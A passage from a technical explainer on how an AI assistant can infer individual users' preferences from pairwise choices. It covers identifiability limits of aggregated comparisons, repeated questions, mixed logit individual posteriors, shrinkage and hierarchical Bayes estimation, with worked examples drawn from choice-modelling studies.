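times the average utility that the method achieves. This factor is 1.08 at $\mu = 1$ and 2.5 at $\mu = 5$. It may seem odd that less noise makes the problem worse. With a lot of noise, choice probabilities are nearly proportional to utility differences, so the share of picks tracks average utility. With little noise, a user with a strong preference and one with a moderate preference both pick the same answer almost every time, and the difference in strength disappears from the data.

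Fitting one reward function to everybody's choices doesn't avoid the problem, because the result can differ from the average reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. One type gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, another reverses these rewards, and the third gives 1 to medium summaries and 0 to the rest. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have an average of 1, but a single fitted reward function ranks medium summaries first. They also found that changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the resulting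 ranking for 306 of 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions.

### What linear utility adds

These impossibility results are compatible with the theorem of Fox and colleagues, because the results don't assume any link between a person's utilities for different pairs of answers, whereas linear utility provides one. Suppose A is 100 words shorter than B and otherwise equal, and the utility differences above come from brevity coefficients of 2 and −4 per hundred words. In the uniform population, everyone has a coefficient of 0.14. If the assistant varies the number of words saved, the share who pick the shorter answer changes as follows.

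| Words saved | Divided population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.6% | 51.8% |
| 100 | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| 200 | 58.9% | 57.1% |

One anonymous choice per person is now enough to tell the two populations apart. When the difference in length is small, most of the divided population picks the longer answer. Logit probabilities are almost linear in utility near zero, so the share of picks reflects the average coefficient of −0.4. This is the first step of Bajari and colleagues' proof, and it works even with two options.

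But the conclusion depends on utility being linear. Suppose instead that everyone has the same tastes, slightly disliking small cuts and liking large ones. Utility differences of −0.05, 0.14 and 0.36 at the three lengths would reproduce the divided population's choices exactly. An analyst can't use single choices to distinguish a divided population with linear tastes from a uniform population with curved ones. The theorem rules out the second possibility by assuming linearity, so the analyst has to defend that assumption on other grounds.

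### Asking the same person more than once

Repeating a question can distinguish the populations without any assumption about attributes. If users answer the original question twice, 46.6% of the divided population pick A both times, compared with 28.7% of the uniform population. A sample of about thirty people is enough to detect this difference at two standard errors.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that, in general, asking each person the same question twice reveals how tastes vary. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the covariance between a person's two answers equals the variance across people in their average answer. An equivalent check is to compare how often two people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. These rates are 49.7% and 14.0% in the divided population, and both are 49.7% in the uniform one. Repetition doesn't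 reveal how many users had no preference and answered only because they had to, but the paper shows that an option to abstain does.

The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given their tastes, but someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it. If everyone did so, 53.6% would pick A both times in either population, and one-off noise would look like lasting differences in taste. Shirali and colleagues propose collecting two choices from each person, which can be on different questions. They train a model to predict the two choices jointly, then use it to estimate how people would answer the same question twice. This avoids repeated answers, but it relies on the model generalizing correctly.

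Two answers per person still don't determine which option has the higher average utility. If 55% of users had a utility difference of about +2.4 and 45% had about −2.6, then 53.6% would pick A when asked once and 46.6% would pick it both times when asked twice, the same as in the original divided population. But their average difference is +0.15, so A has the higher average utility. Asking a third time would distinguish the two populations, because 42.6% of this one would pick A all three times, compared with 41.0% of the original.

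Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions a ranking by average utility takes. With the noise scale set to 1, a person who picks A with probability $p$ has a utility difference of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $p^k$ is the probability of picking A $k$ times in a row, so $d$ repeated answers let us estimate the first $d$ terms. The rest of the sum shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, the number of repetitions needed for each user and task is on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$. A gap ten times smaller therefore adds only a fixed number of repetitions, but the number of users and tasks has to grow roughly as $1/\Delta^2$.

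Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic rate. The results of $d$ answers depend only on the first $d$ moments of $p$ across people, and Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of populations that share those moments but rank the options in opposite orders. The exact number of repetitions needed depends on how strong preferences can be. In the 60/40 population, where some users have a difference of 4, the average of the sum doesn't have the correct sign until the twelfth term is included.

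A less careful method can need far more repetitions, on the order of $1/\Delta^2$. If the analyst estimates each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, restricts it to the possible range and averages the results, the estimates have a bias that shrinks only with the square root of the number of repetitions. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods repeats each question a random number of times. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average, though some users would have to answer many more.

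Existing datasets contain few suitable repetitions. Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Few of these votes are likely to repeat the same comparison, because users submit their own prompts. The training method must also account for who made each choice. Gölz and colleagues show that standard reward-model training, which pools all comparisons, has the same worst-case loss however many comparisons each user makes.

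A developer who knows each person's type can also recover average reward by a method from Shirali and colleagues, which puts each comparison to one person of every type and keeps only unanimous results. Among those results, the odds of A over B are $e$ raised to the sum of the users' utility differences (A minus B). For a panel of three users with a difference of +2 and two with −4, unanimous votes for B are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as common as unanimous votes for A, which correctly favours B. But this panel is unanimous less than 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any consistent member of a broad class of methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons has to discard the disagreements.

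They also tested this approach on the language model Llama-3-8B, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. A reward function trained on unanimous choices agreed with the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for the usual method. The usual method therefore did much better here than in its worst case, but the simulated users differed only in their taste for length.

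### Populations with only a few types

Instead of assuming linear utility, an analyst can assume that there are only a few types of user, each with its own Bradley–Terry model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that anonymous comparisons generically identify a mixture of two such types if there are at least five options. The data then determine each type's share of the population and its utilities, up to an additive constant, except in a set of special cases with zero volume in the space of possible populations.

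Counting equations and unknowns shows why five options could be enough. With $n$ options, the unknowns are $n-1$ utility differences for each of the two types and the share of users in the first type, or $2n-1$ in total. The data supply one choice share for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Four options give six shares for seven unknowns, while five give ten shares for nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to prove uniqueness.

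The exceptions include two equally large types with exactly opposite tastes, since choices between any two options then split 50–50. Another is the population that Gölz and colleagues use for their worst case, which also has two types and produces only even splits. Such populations are rare in a mathematical sense, but populations close to them produce nearly even splits, and separating their types would take a great deal of data. The result also covers only two types. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley–Terry models as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

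### What a known population leaves open

Suppose a developer has overcome these difficulties and knows that brevity coefficients follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The assistant can then infer only that a new user's coefficient probably lies between −0.1 and 1.1. Choices from another million people would not narrow this range, because it reflects real differences between users rather than uncertainty about the population.

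## How does a population model sharpen the estimate for one person?

A known population gives the assistant a starting range for a new user, and the user's choices can then narrow it. Suppose that 20% of users pick the short answer with probability 0.8, and the other 80% pick it with probability 0.3. A new user picks the short answer. Among 1,000 users, 160 of the 200 in the minority and 240 of the 800 in the majority would do the same. The probability that the new user belongs to the minority is therefore 160/400, or 0.40, up from 0.20. If the user picks the short answer a second time, the probability rises to 0.64, and after a third time it rises to 0.83.

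Each pick of the short answer multiplies the odds that the user belongs to the minority by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Each pick of the thorough answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so one thorough pick after three short ones would lower the probability to 0.58. The assistant's predictions change more slowly than its estimate of the user's type. It would put the chance of a short pick at 40% before seeing any choices, and at 50%, 62% and 71% after one, two and three short picks.

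### The individual posterior

The same reasoning works when taste coefficients vary continuously. Write $y$ for the user's sequence of choices. There are two ways to express how common a combination of $\beta$ and $y$ is. One starts with the density of $\beta$ in the population and multiplies it by the probability that a person with those coefficients makes the choices $y$. The other starts with the overall probability of $y$ and multiplies it by the density of $\beta$ among the people who make those choices. Both give the same result, so

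$$h(\beta \mid y, \theta)\,P(y \mid \theta) = P(y \mid \beta)\,g(\beta \mid \theta),$$

and dividing by $P(y \mid \theta)$ gives the individual posterior:

$$h(\beta \mid y, \theta) = \frac{P(y \mid \beta)\,g(\beta \mid \theta)}{P(y \mid \theta)}.$$

Here $P(y \mid \beta)$ is the product of the logit probabilities of the user's choices, and $P(y \mid \theta)$ is the mixed logit probability of the whole sequence. In the *Week 12* lecture slides, Woerman describes this posterior as the distribution of tastes among everyone who would make the same choices in the same situations. After three short picks, that group is 83% minority users and 17% majority users, and the data don't show which kind this user is.

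### How to compute it

Analysts compute the posterior by simulation, as they do the mixed logit probability:

1. Estimate $\theta$ by simulated maximum likelihood. For a trial value of $\theta$, simulate the mixed logit probability of each person's choices and add up the logarithms across people. Then search for the $\theta$ that gives the highest total.
2. Draw many values of $\beta$ from the estimated population distribution.
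3. For each draw, calculate the probability that a person with those coefficients would make this user's choices.
4. Use these probabilities as weights, scaled to sum to one, and average the draws.

For example, suppose brevity coefficients have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, as before. A user sees two pairs of answers that cover the same points but differ by 300 words, and picks the longer answer both times. With only five draws, the calculation looks like this:

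| Draw of $\beta$ | Probability of two long picks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.250 | 0.656 |
| 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The weighted average is 0.14. With many more draws, the posterior mean settles at 0.17 and the posterior standard deviation at 0.26. Biogeme's *Calculation of individual level parameters*, a guide to software for choice models, uses an equivalent formula for the mean: the average of the product of $\beta$ and the choice probability, divided by the average choice probability.

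The maximum likelihood estimate from these two picks alone would be minus infinity. The posterior mean is still positive, because only 5% of the population dislikes brevity and two choices are weak evidence. But the probability that this user dislikes brevity has risen from 5% to 26%. The assistant predicts the user's next choice by averaging the logit probabilities with the same weights. For another pair of this kind, the predicted chance of a short pick falls from 78% to 61%.

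The assistant needs only the last three steps for a new user, so it can update its estimate for that person after every choice without refitting the population model. These steps treat the estimate of $\theta$ as exact. *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (Revelt and Train, 1999) allows for error in that estimate by repeating the calculation for many values of $\theta$ drawn from the estimate's sampling distribution and averaging the results. Hierarchical Bayes accounts for this uncertainty by estimating $\theta$ and everyone's coefficients together.

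### How much weight the user's own choices get

When the likelihood and the population distribution are both roughly normal, there is a simple approximation for the posterior mean. Let $\hat\beta$ be the estimate from the user's choices alone, $I$ the Fisher information in those choices, and $m$ and $\sigma$ the population mean and standard deviation. Then

$$E[\beta \mid y] \approx w\hat\beta + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{I}{I + 1/\sigma^2},$$

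and the posterior variance is about $1/(I + 1/\sigma^2)$. Statisticians call this pull toward the population mean shrinkage. It is strongest when the user has made few choices or when people differ little.

For a user with a coefficient of 0.5, ten choices between answers that differ by 100 words provide information of about 2.35. The population provides $1/0.3^2 \approx 11.1$, so the user's own choices get a weight of only 17%. The posterior standard deviation is 0.27, compared with a standard error of 0.65 from the user's choices alone. Almost all of this improvement comes from knowing the population, since the standard deviation was already 0.30 before the user chose anything. If the answers differ by 300 words, the user's choices get a weight of 55% and the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.20.

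A single choice reveals more about a person when tastes vary widely relative to the noise. In Train's fishing example, the taste for campgrounds has a standard deviation of 1.655 across anglers. If an angler picks a site with a campground over an otherwise identical site without one, the probability that the angler likes campgrounds rises from 53% to about 77%.

### How fast the estimates improve

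Revelt and Train measured the improvement in a simulation, where they knew each customer's true coefficients. They created 50 data sets, each with 300 customers who chose among three options. Two coefficients were the same for everyone, and two followed normal distributions with a mean and variance of 1. They calculated each customer's posterior mean from 1, 10, 20 or 50 choices. The table shows approximate averages for the two varying coefficients. The last column, the square of the third, is the share of the population variance that the posterior means account for.

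| Choices per customer | Average error of posterior mean | Standard deviation of posterior means | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 79% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 90% |

The first ten choices cut the average error by almost half, but the next forty reduced it by only another 0.20. Estimates in real applications would be somewhat less accurate, because Revelt and Train used the true population distribution instead of an estimate. Using 1,000 or 10,000 draws gave almost identical results, and using 100 was only slightly less accurate.

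In real data, an analyst can see how far apart the posterior means are but can't observe the errors, and the spread can overstate how much the estimates have improved. If the analyst knew everyone's tastes exactly, the standard deviation of the posterior means would equal that of the population, which is 1 here. After one choice it is already 0.41, but the average error has fallen by only a tenth. Revelt and Train explain that some posterior means move away from the person's true coefficient, and these movements also add to the spread. In the two-type example, 400 of 1,000 users pick the short answer once, and 240 of them belong to the majority. The assistant doubles its probability that these 240 users are in the minority, so their estimates get worse.

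Comparing variances is more accurate. The population variance equals the variance of the posterior means plus the average variance within each person's posterior. A standard deviation of 0.41 therefore means that one choice explains 17% of the variance and leaves 83% unexplained. For normal distributions, the average error is about 0.8 times the square root of the unexplained variance. This gives 0.73, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.25 for the four cases, very close to what Revelt and Train found.

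### Predicting a choice the model has not seen

Revelt and Train also applied the method to 361 residential electricity customers. Each customer faced 8 to 12 hypothetical choices among four suppliers, which differed in price, contract length, familiarity and whether rates varied by time of day or season. They estimated the population distribution from every choice except each customer's last, then tried to predict that last choice.

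The posterior means differed a lot between customers. The average customer disliked long contracts, with a coefficient of −0.21 per year, but the first customer had a posterior mean of +0.20 and the third had −0.40. Revelt and Train concluded that the first customer wanted a long-term contract and that the local utility could profit by offering one. Their figures don't fully justify being this confident. The coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.39 across the population, and the posterior means had a standard deviation of 0.33, so a typical customer's posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the first customer's posterior is typical and roughly normal, there is about a one in six chance that this customer dislikes long contracts.

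The predictions improved considerably. Using only the population distribution, the model gave the option that the customer went on to choose an average probability of 0.35. With the customer's earlier choices, this rose to 0.50. The probability increased for 260 customers, by 0.26 on average, and decreased for the other 101, by 0.12 on average. Revelt and Train suggest four reasons for the failures:

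- The survey made each question different from the others, so the last one could involve a trade-off that the customer had not faced before.
- The model left out attributes that had no significant effect in the population as a whole, but some customers may have cared about them.
- Some customers may have answered erratically, without applying the same tastes to the last question.
- Chance alone can make a customer's last choice look unlike the earlier ones.

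Chance could explain a large share of the failures. In the two-type example, the assistant's model is exactly right, yet using a user's first choice worsens the prediction of the second whenever the two choices differ, which happens 40% of the time. A failure rate of 101 in 361 is therefore not evidence of a faulty model.

Revelt and Train got an even higher average probability, 0.55, by treating each customer's posterior mean as their exact tastes. They suggest the posteriors may overstate the uncertainty, or the result may simply follow from the curvature of the logit formula. But average probability is a poor way to compare these methods because it rewards overconfidence. If a customer will pick an option with probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 scores an average of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.60. Scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability avoids this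 problem.

*Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) reports similar gains in two larger data sets and includes a comparison with a model that gives everyone the same coefficients. One data set tracked 373 people's trips by phone, and the other asked 2,147 people in the UK to choose among COVID-19 vaccines. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the option each person chose.

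| Prediction | Same coefficients for everyone | Mixed model, population only | Mixed model, with the person's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later trips, after a median of 23 trips | 0.774 | 0.735 | 0.857 |
| A new person's fourth trip, after three trips | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.815 |
| Sixth vaccine choice, after five choices | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.465 |

In all three cases, the mixed model did worse than the simpler one until it used the person's own choices. So a better model of how tastes vary may not improve predictions for a user whose choices the assistant has never seen. The first trip from a new person raised the probability by 0.062, and three trips raised it by 0.089. After a median of 23 trips, up to three more raised it by only 0.004. Once the model used a person's own choices, their sex, age group and income group added at most 0.006. The gain on the vaccine data also appeared in the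 logarithmic score, so overconfidence doesn't explain it.

Maximum likelihood chooses $\theta$ to make everyone's sequences most probable, which is already the same as choosing it to predict each choice from that person's earlier ones. In the two-type example, the probability of three short picks is $0.2 \times 0.8^3 + 0.8 \times 0.3^3 = 0.124$, and the assistant's successive predictions of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.62 multiply to the same number. Hess and van Cranenburgh show that this equality holds for any population distribution and any number of choices.

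But better predictions don't prove that the model has recovered people's tastes. For example, people usually make outbound and return trips by the same mode of transport, and the mixed model treats all such repetition as evidence of lasting tastes. Hess and van Cranenburgh warn that this can make tastes appear to vary more across people than they do. The shrinkage formula would then give each person's choices too much weight.

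### Checking that posteriors average to the population

If the population model is right, everyone's individual posteriors should average back to the population distribution. Let $m(y)$ be the actual share of people who make the choices $y$. The average posterior is

$$\sum_y m(y)\,h(\beta \mid y, \theta) = g(\beta \mid \theta)\sum_y \frac{m(y)}{P(y \mid \theta)}\,P(y \mid \beta).$$

When the model predicts the correct shares, $m(y) = P(y \mid \theta)$ and the fraction equals one. The remaining probabilities sum to one, which leaves $g(\beta \mid \theta)$. In the two-type example, 40% of users pick the short answer and get a 0.40 probability of being in the minority, while the other 60% get 0.067. The average is 0.20, the true size of the minority. If 60% of real users picked the short answer, the average would be 0.27, which would show that something was wrong with the model.

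Revelt and Train say a mismatch could come from a wrong specification, too few draws, too small a sample, or a search for $\theta$ that stopped at a local maximum. Their models passed the check when they used the point estimate of $\theta$. When they also allowed for uncertainty in $\theta$, three of the four assumed shapes for the population distribution failed. With normal distributions, for example, the estimated mean coefficient for time-of-day rates was −8.3, but the posteriors averaged −9.2. That average was closer to the mean of the fourth model, which used lognormal distributions for the two rate coefficients and fitted the data best. Revelt and Train took this as a sign that the other three shapes were wrong, but they could not explain why those models had passed the simpler check.

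A model can also pass the check and still be wrong about individuals, because the check depends only on how often people make each sequence of choices. Suppose an analyst believes that half of users pick the short answer 60% of the time and half pick it 20% of the time, but the original 20/80 population is the true one. With one or two choices per person, both models predict the same share for each sequence, so the wrong one passes. But if a user picks the short answer twice, the true model gives a 64% chance that this user picks short answers 80% of the time, while the analyst's model rules out any rate above 60%.

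Hess (2010), in *Conditional parameter estimates from Mixed Logit models*, found this problem in data from 230 people in Denmark, who each made about eight choices between routes that differed in travel time and cost. Hess fitted five population distributions with different shapes, and all five passed the averaging check. They gave broadly similar posterior means for people who cared little about cost, but two gave much more extreme values than the others for people who cared a lot about it. The assumed shape therefore matters most for people far from the average, for whom there are fewer similar people to learn from.

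### Why a posterior mean is not a person's true taste

A posterior mean converges to a person's true coefficients only as the number of that person's choices grows without limit. Sarrias (2020), in *Individual-specific posterior distributions from Mixed Logit models*, notes that published studies have used posterior means based on very few choices without checking their reliability. In Hess's data, the standard deviation of the posterior means was on average just over half that of the population, so the means accounted for about a third of the variance. Hess thinks this may be enough to sort people into groups, but not to calculate what each person would pay for a faster trip.

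Shrinkage can also mislead by making posterior means look more plausible than the population distribution. Hess's model with normal distributions implied that 20% of people prefer longer journeys, which seems unlikely, but almost nobody had a posterior mean that implied this preference. Other researchers have treated similar results as an advantage of posterior means, but Sarrias points out that shrinkage may explain them, since posterior means always vary less than the tastes they estimate.

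In the brevity example, 5% of users dislike brevity. Suppose the assistant sees each user make ten choices between answers that differ by 100 words and cover the same points. Even a user who picks the longer answer all ten times gets a posterior mean of 0.04, so nobody's posterior mean is negative. An analyst who looked only at the means would conclude that everyone likes brevity, but the full posterior for the user who always picked the longer answer gives a 44% chance that they dislike it.

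Using only the means causes a further error when the assistant needs a trade-off between attributes. Suppose it knows that a user's brevity coefficient is 0.6, but the coefficient on coverage is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The user would give up either three points of coverage or one to save 100 words, so the average is two. Dividing the posterior means gives $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ instead. Hess notes that earlier studies of the value of travel time made this mistake. The assistant can avoid it by calculating the trade-off for each draw of $\beta$ before averaging, which also shows how uncertain the answer is.

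## How does hierarchical Bayes estimation work, and how few questions does it need?

Hierarchical Bayes estimates the population distribution and everyone's taste coefficients together, so each person's estimates account for uncertainty about the population. Marketing researchers adopted it in the 1990s because they rarely have much data on any one customer. Allenby and Rossi write in *Hierarchical Bayes Model* that people often tire after 15 to 20 survey questions, and that purchase histories with more than 20 observations are rare for most products.

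### The three levels

The same two researchers describe the model elsewhere as a likelihood with two stages of priors (Rossi and Allenby, in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, from 2003). That makes three levels:

- Person $i$'s choices follow the logit model with coefficients $\beta_i$.
- The coefficients follow a normal distribution across people, with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each taste, and the other entries show which tastes tend to go together.
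- The population values $m$ and $\Sigma$ have prior distributions of their own. The analyst chooses these and usually makes them very wide.

Multiplying the levels together gives the joint posterior for all the unknowns:

$$p(\beta_1,\dots,\beta_N, m, \Sigma \mid y) \;\propto\; p(m,\Sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid \beta_i)\, g(\beta_i \mid m, \Sigma).$$

This distribution can have thousands of dimensions. Allenby and Rossi's main example is a survey of 946 bank customers with 14 part-worths each, which makes more than 13,000 individual coefficients. No formula gives their averages, so software estimates them by drawing samples from the distribution.

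### One cycle of the sampler

The method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, produces a long series of draws in which each draw depends on the one before. With the right rule for moving between draws, the series visits each combination of values in proportion to its posterior probability. The usual rule updates one group of unknowns at a time and holds the rest at their current values. Suppose there are 100 users and brevity is the only taste. One cycle then has three steps:

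1. **Draw the mean.** Treat the users' current coefficients as if they were data. With a very wide prior, the new $m$ comes from a normal distribution centred on their average, with variance $\sigma^2/N$. If the coefficients currently average 0.52 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, this distribution has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.03.
2. **Draw the covariance.** With one taste, this means adding up the squared distances between the coefficients and $m$, then dividing by a random number from a chi-squared distribution with about $N$ degrees of freedom. If the squares add up to 9, the new $\sigma$ will usually fall between 0.28 and 0.32. With several tastes, the inverse Wishart distribution does the same job for a whole matrix.
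3. **Update each person.** Propose a new value $\beta'$ by adding a small random step to the person's current $\beta_i$, and compute

$$r = \frac{P(y_i \mid \beta')\, g(\beta' \mid m, \Sigma)}{P(y_i \mid \beta_i)\, g(\beta_i \mid m, \Sigma)}.$$

In this Metropolis step, the sampler moves to $\beta'$ if $r$ is at least 1. Otherwise, it moves with probability $r$ and stays put if it doesn't move.

Suppose the sampler proposes moving from 0.5 to 0.3 for the coefficient of the user who twice picked the longer of two answers that differed by 300 words. The two picks are 2.5 times as probable at 0.3 as at 0.5, and 0.3 is 0.8 times as common as 0.5 in the population. The product is 2.0, so the sampler moves to 0.3. A later proposal to return to 0.5 would be accepted half the time, so the series spends about twice as long near 0.3 as near 0.5.

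The first two steps depend on the choices only through the current individual coefficients. The third step doesn't require the mixed logit probability $P(y \mid \theta)$, because it would appear in both the numerator and denominator of $r$ and cancel. The sampler therefore avoids the integral that makes maximum likelihood estimation slow.

Early draws depend on where the series started, so analysts discard them. In the bank survey, Allenby and Rossi ran 20,000 cycles, and the draws settled after about 6,000. The average of a user's remaining draws estimates their posterior mean, and the share of those draws below zero estimates the probability that they dislike brevity. If a sampler moves too slowly, its draws stay close together and can make the posterior look narrower than it is. Rossi and Allenby recommend testing the sampler on simulated data, where the analyst knows the right answer.

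Sampling can also take too long with many people and many tastes. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) studies faster methods that fit a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of drawing from it. In one simulation, these methods' estimates of four parameters were all within 0.03 of the sampler's. In another, two versions estimated one measure of how much tastes vary at less than half its true value. Underestimating this variation would make shrinkage too strong.

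### When uncertainty about the population matters

Suppose a developer knows that $\sigma$ is 0.3 but has to estimate $m$ from other users, who have each made ten choices between answers that differ by 100 words. If that estimate has standard error $s$, the posterior variance for a new user is roughly

$$\frac{1}{I + 1/\sigma^2} + (1-w)^2 s^2.$$

The first term is the variance with a fixed population. The second is added because the user's estimate gives $m$ weight $1-w$ and so includes that share of any error in $m$. For a new user who has also made ten such choices, the formula gives the following.

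| Other users | Standard error of $m$ | Posterior standard deviation, $m$ fixed | Posterior standard deviation, $m$ uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With 100 users, uncertainty about the mean hardly matters. The spread of tastes is harder to estimate, and it determines how much weight the user's own choices get. The standard error of $\sigma^2$ is about 0.07, nearly as large as the true value of 0.09. An estimate one standard error too low would give the user's ten choices a weight of 4% instead of 17%, and an estimate one standard error too high would give them 28%. With 10,000 users, errors of one standard error either way would change the weight only to 16% or 19%. An analyst who fixes $\theta$ at its estimate commits to one of these weights, whereas a hierarchical model averages over all of them.

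Rossi and Allenby describe the fixed-$\theta$ method, empirical Bayes, as an approximation to the full hierarchical model. The two give nearly the same answer when the sample has many people and only a few tastes vary. Revelt and Train repeat the calculation with many draws of $\theta$, which accounts for much of the uncertainty about $\theta$ that the full model includes. The analyst's priors on $m$ and $\Sigma$ also matter little in large samples, but how large the sample must be depends on the number of tastes. Two tastes have three variances and covariances to estimate, while the 14 part-worths in the bank survey have 105.

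### Fewer questions than tastes

Estimating a person's tastes from their choices alone requires questions that span all $K$ attributes. A hierarchical model doesn't require this, because it adds information from the population, $\Sigma^{-1}$, to the information from the person's choices, $I_i$. Since $\Sigma^{-1}$ covers every taste, the sum $I_i + \Sigma^{-1}$ is invertible even if the person has answered only one question. The estimate of a taste that no question has tested then depends on the other tastes.

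Suppose coverage coefficients have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation with brevity coefficients is −0.6. The assistant has only shown this user pairs of answers that cover the same points. If the user's choices raise the brevity estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, the coverage estimate moves by

$$-0.6 \times \frac{0.2}{0.3} \times 0.2 = -0.08,$$

which takes it from 0.30 to 0.22. This helps less than it may seem. Even if the assistant knew the brevity coefficient exactly, the standard deviation for coverage would fall only from 0.20 to 0.16, and no number of further questions about length alone would reduce it any more. In general, a correlation of $\rho$ lets one taste explain a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in another.

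The bank survey relied heavily on this. The bank wanted to sell credit cards outside its home region, and each customer made 13 to 17 choices between two cards that differed in two attributes. No customer saw trade-offs among all the attributes. For example, a customer who traded interest rates against annual fees did not choose between rebates and credit lines. One customer's choices were therefore not enough to estimate all 14 of that customer's part-worths separately, but the 14,799 choices together were enough to estimate the population model.

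Some of the correlations it found were strong. The part-worths for a medium fee and a low fee, both relative to a high one, had a correlation of 0.93, so learning one reveals most of the other. Customers who cared about low fees also tended to mind less that a bank was out of state, with a correlation of 0.55, which explains 30% of the variance in feelings about out-of-state banks. For low interest rates, the correlation was 0.18, which explains only 3%. An analyst can estimate such a correlation from the data only if some people answer questions about both attributes. Otherwise, the estimate mostly reflects the analyst's prior.

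Correlations also changed the advice to the bank. On average, a low interest rate made up for the out-of-state penalty better than a low fee did, by 0.7 units of utility. But the low rate strongly attracted fewer customers, with 4.5% having a net utility above 10, compared with 7.5% for the low fee. The survey could establish these percentages for the population without identifying which customers were in the 7.5%. For one randomly chosen customer, the posteriors for a low fee and a high rebate were wide and centred near zero, although the population averages were 4.2 and 2.5. Allenby and Rossi warn that using point estimates for such a person leads to overconfident predictions.

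### What demographics add

The population model can also use what the analyst knows about a person before any choices. Let $z_i$ list covariates such as age, income and gender. The second level becomes

$$\beta_i = \Gamma z_i + \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim N(0, \Sigma),$$

where each row of $\Gamma$ holds the effects of the covariates on one taste. In the sampler, a regression of the current $\beta_i$ on $z_i$ replaces the draw of the mean. Estimates then shrink toward the average for people with the same covariates instead of the average for everyone, and $\Sigma$ describes only the differences that remain.

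In the bank survey, those remaining differences were large. Women put 1.3 more weight than men on a low annual fee, but among customers of the same age, income and gender, this part-worth still had a standard deviation of 3.7. If half the customers were women, the difference between the sexes would account for only about 3% of the variance. Similarly, being 50 years older lowered the part-worth for a low interest rate by 1.25, while the remaining standard deviation was 3.0. These results are consistent with the small gain from demographics that Hess and van Cranenburgh found in people's trips. Knowing a user's age or gender may slightly improve an assistant's first guess, but it is a poor substitute for observing a few choices.

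### How far can a questionnaire shrink?

Conjoint analysis is the standard marketing method for measuring part-worths, the values a person places on each attribute of a product. People rate or choose among hypothetical products, and the analyst infers the part-worths from their answers. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested how short such a survey could be. They took people's evaluations of a full set of product descriptions, deleted some at random and estimated the part-worths from the rest. The hierarchical model recovered how part-worths varied across people and produced individual estimates, even when a person had too few evaluations left for a separate least-squares regression. It also let the amount of noise vary by person, to allow for differences in how people use a rating scale. A rating carries more information than a choice between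 two options, so an assistant that sees only choices would need more observations.

Lenk and colleagues also analysed whether a researcher with a fixed budget should recruit more people or ask each person more questions. The logic is easiest to follow for the average taste. With $N$ people who give $T$ answers each, the estimate of the average has variance

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{s^2}{T}\right),$$

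where $s^2$ now stands for the noise in one answer. If recruiting a person costs as much as $c$ answers, the variance is lowest at $T = (s/\sigma)\sqrt{c}$. The more tastes vary relative to noise, the fewer questions each person should get, which is also what Lenk and colleagues found when everyone evaluates the same products. For a choice between answers that differ by 100 words, $s^2$ is about 4.3. With $c = 20$, the best number of questions is about 31 if brevity coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.3, and about nine if it is 1.

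That rule is right for learning about a population but can be wrong for learning about one person. Spreading the same number of questions over more people improves the estimates of $m$ and $\Sigma$ but widens each person's posterior. If the standard deviation of tastes is 1, nine choices leave a person's posterior standard deviation at about 0.57, however many other people take part.

The analysis also assumes that survey length doesn't affect the quality of answers. Lenk and colleagues note that most research finds quality falls as surveys get longer, which would strengthen the case for short ones.

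### What short histories are worth

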